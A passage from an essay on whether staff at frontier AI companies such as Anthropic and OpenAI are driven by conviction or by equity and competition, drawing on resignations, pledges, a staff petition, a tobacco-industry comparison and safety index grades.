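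Altman's dismissal was more complicated than the clash between safety and profit that people often describe. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are closer than they seem, because a board that can't trust what it hears about safety has a reason to act before it has evidence of any particular danger.

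OpenAI's directors had the legal power to stop the company but very little practical power to do so, because Microsoft would have hired the staff and continued the work. Anthropic's oversight trust could face the same difficulty if it tried to stop the company against the wishes of employees every competitor would like to hire.

### Joining Anthropic, and taking the shares

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying how advanced AI might go wrong. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, and published his reasons.

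He isn't a utopist in Leahy's sense. He thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and cures and economic growth don't currently justify it. He thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway.

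Carlsmith joined because he thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it. A leading company can show that its own models behave in alarming ways, set standards for others to copy, and argue for regulation with unusual authority. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things when that would severely damage its business, and he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

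He expected the job to affect his judgement, because people absorb the views of those around them. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. He also agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there. He said he would consider being unable to do the public writing he wanted a strong reason to leave. These precautions resemble a company stating in advance what would change its mind.

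Readers were more concerned about Carlsmith's shares. One argued that people whose work might show a model to be unsafe should refuse equity, because such a finding could cost them a fortune. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to take the equity for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family. Another Anthropic employee with shares said the value of those shares had never come to mind when arguing for something that would cost the company money, and that friends, status and a stable job were probably stronger sources of bias. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

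The employee may well be right about colleagues and status, but the shares are still worth addressing because they are much easier to deal with. Anthropic could pay its safety staff the same amount in cash instead of shares. Carlsmith also considered this, and pointed out that if safety staff simply gave up their shares, their jobs would pay far less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose those jobs instead.

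Promising to give the money away doesn't solve the problem. According to one employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half. With the match, her charities should receive $20 million. If the share price halves before she donates, she loses $2.5 million and her charities lose $10 million. A colleague with the same shares and no pledge loses $5 million. If she cares about her causes as much as herself, she has more reason than her colleague to protect the share price.

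That makes her hard to classify by the money test. She might work without pay, which would suggest an ideological motive, but her ideals now depend on the company's commercial success.

### People who left, and people who stayed

Jacob Coxon's resignation comes closer to testing whether conviction can outweigh money. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, when he resigned in September 2026. He told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he did not give up everything. But he also said he was leaving the industry, and his decision is difficult to explain without conviction.

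Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no competitor would be as careful. If he is right, staff with quite different beliefs are doing much the same thing, as the rival explanation predicts. However, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He feared what the pressure would lead it to do later.

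Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, since nobody involved believes they can stop alone. Benton (2026) describes former colleagues in similar terms in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

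A letter can help with this trap, because each signatory learns how many others share the worry. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. (Nolan puts the number above 1,300.) But the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and according to a reporter's notes reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman called the petition "very important" and said that OpenAI had taken part in its "language", so it was hardly a revolt. In 2023 OpenAI's staff did threaten their employer, and they got what they wanted in less than a week. They could probably stop an unsafe training run just as quickly if as many of them were willing to walk out over it.

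David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, blamed the company's culture. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI had succeeded through trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning.

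Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, reads the essay as saying that OpenAI has the same cultural problems as the rest of Silicon Valley. A company that makes shopping apps could also work by trial and error, even if its staff had no beliefs about AGI. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

After three and a half years, Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Gao says the company has roughly doubled in size every year he has been there. If it doubled every year during Robinson's time, at most 9% of its current staff could have been there as long as he had, even if nobody else had left. Many newcomers bring the habits of Google or Amazon. OpenAI also lost its heads of ethics and safety systems in 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).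 By then, according to The Next Web, it had taken less than two years to disband three teams concerned with the long-term dangers of AI.

Resignations like these are good evidence that some developers act on their convictions, but they can also make the company less likely to respond to the next warning. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees put the chance of disaster at 20% and the other 700 put it at 2%, so the average is 7.4%. If 200 of the worried employees leave and the company replaces them with people who say 2%, the average falls to 3.8%, even though nobody has changed their mind or seen new evidence. A survey of staff before and after an incident could therefore be badly misleading unless it also followed the people who left.

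Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked researchers to go. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources. But he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon's description, in *Time*, of colleagues who had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Bengio is also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which he says lacks people like those he is addressing. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

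The usual reply is that people who stay keep their influence, and that Rotblat's departure did not slow the atomic bomb. This is plausible for a senior researcher like Hubinger, but less so for someone whose advice the company rarely takes. Gao says most people who leave OpenAI over extinction risk do so because they feel sidelined or unhappy. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). Someone who intends to stay for influence could write down what they expect to change within a year, then check whether it did.

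Coxon almost certainly had more influence by leaving than by staying. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, but more than 100 million people or accounts saw his post within days, senators from both parties responded to the alarm, and Amodei called for a slowdown the same week. Other people who resign can't count on a similar response. Lichtenberg notes that a nearly identical post by Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about 1 million. He thinks Coxon benefited from public anger about data centres and from the way attention attracts more attention, neither of which depends on how strong the evidence is.

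Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, which assesses AI companies from outside. He gave up whatever say he had in Anthropic's decisions, but he may still see evidence that most outsiders can't, and Anthropic no longer decides whether he gets promoted.

### What would separate ideology from interest

Tobacco companies are strong evidence that a business can suppress knowledge of a lethal risk without being driven by a vision of the future. In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar, the heads of the main American manufacturers met in New York to plan a response. The next month they published a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994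 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

The tobacco firms also used some of the methods described in the LessWrong essay. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever again and again for nicotine. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory in 1984.

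AI companies have let senior staff give warnings that no tobacco company allowed, such as a head of research saying that the product had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Conviction is one likely reason, and another is that the warnings hurt sales less. A smoker who learned that cigarettes cause cancer might stop buying them, while someone who hears that AI could become dangerously powerful may conclude that it must be useful. Coxon insists that the fear is "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up Anthropic shares when he said so, but sincere fear can still help sales.

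In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport argues the opposite, that AI companies are acting against their commercial interests. He distinguishes ordinary coding assistants from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop working on these agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. Since they don't stop, he guesses that an ideology of salvation through technology motivates them.

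The form of this argument is right. If a company kept doing something that lost money and served only its vision of AGI, that would be strong evidence of ideology. But it isn't clear that these agents are bad for business. Customers pay for agents that can finish a long job alone, and the persistence that makes an agent good at this also helps it break into a computer system. Companies also use long-running agents to speed up their own research, which any firm in a close race would want to do. Newport would have a better case if he could point to a company developing a dangerous ability with no commercial use.

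Motives are easier to tell apart when circumstances change, because people with different motives should then react differently:

| Change | Mainly interest | Mainly hope for AGI | Mainly fear of worse rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lose their shares | Many leave | Most stay | Most stay |
| Rivals fall far behind | The company slows down if that is cheaper | It keeps going | It slows down |
| A rule slows every company equally | It accepts if profits hold up | It resists, because AGI comes later | It welcomes the rule |

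The last of these changes is the most practical test, since nobody is likely to confiscate the shares. Benton says companies that agreed with each other to hold back would currently risk prosecution under competition law, so a new law would first have to allow such agreements. Leaders who say they are trapped should then support a bill that lets them hold back, including the clauses that would cost them money.

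The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of AI, regularly asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

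Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all began as attempts to build AGI or make it safe, while Meta and Alibaba were large businesses long before they took an interest in it. That fits the view that conviction makes companies more attentive to risk. But xAI and DeepSeek also set out to build very powerful AI, and they scored no better than Meta. Fear of AI isn't enough either, since Elon Musk has warned about it for more than a decade and his company, xAI, still has a D grade.

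Eight companies are too few to settle the matter, especially when they differ in size, country and much else. The index also largely rewards practices that people worried about extinction first promoted, such as publishing a safety framework, so companies that employ such people have an advantage. A company could write excellent documents and still ignore every bad test result. The grades predate the incidents and pauses of 2026. A better measure of responsiveness would be how each company's grade changed in the year after it received bad news about its own models, provided the panel kept the same standards.

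### When belief and interest recommend the same thing

Ideology and self-interest can both explain the same decision. An executive who wants to be first for the money and an idealist who wants to be first to keep AGI out of worse hands will vote for the same training run. The executive may also need the idealist's help to persuade people that the risk is acceptable, while the idealist may depend on the executive for computers.

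Competition may also determine which beliefs survive. Ten groups of people might be equally afraid of AI, with five concluding that nobody should build it and five that they must build it first because they are the most responsible. Only the second five would start companies, attract investors and hire thousands of people. Every frontier company would then have idealists with a good argument for racing, although half of the groups that began with the same fear had reached the opposite conclusion. Competition would have removed the groups that rejected the argument, but a visitor to the companies could easily suppose that the argument had caused the race.

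One commenter on the LessWrong essay thinks it is often sensible to help a responsible company stay in business, because it can use its power for good, but worries that people at so many AI companies believe this about their own employer. If the staff at each of four companies sincerely think theirs is the most responsible of the four, at least three groups are wrong, and they will find it hard to discover which. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

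A belief that mainly serves to justify a company's interests should grow stronger when the company needs it and weaken when acting on it would hurt the company. Anthropic's staff have long believed that safety sometimes requires holding back, but the company weakened its written promise to pause as the competition grew closer. It then delayed its next training run, though no such promise required it to. Weakening the promise looks like the belief changing to suit the company's interests. The delay looks more like the company acting on the belief against its interests, though it lasted only six weeks.
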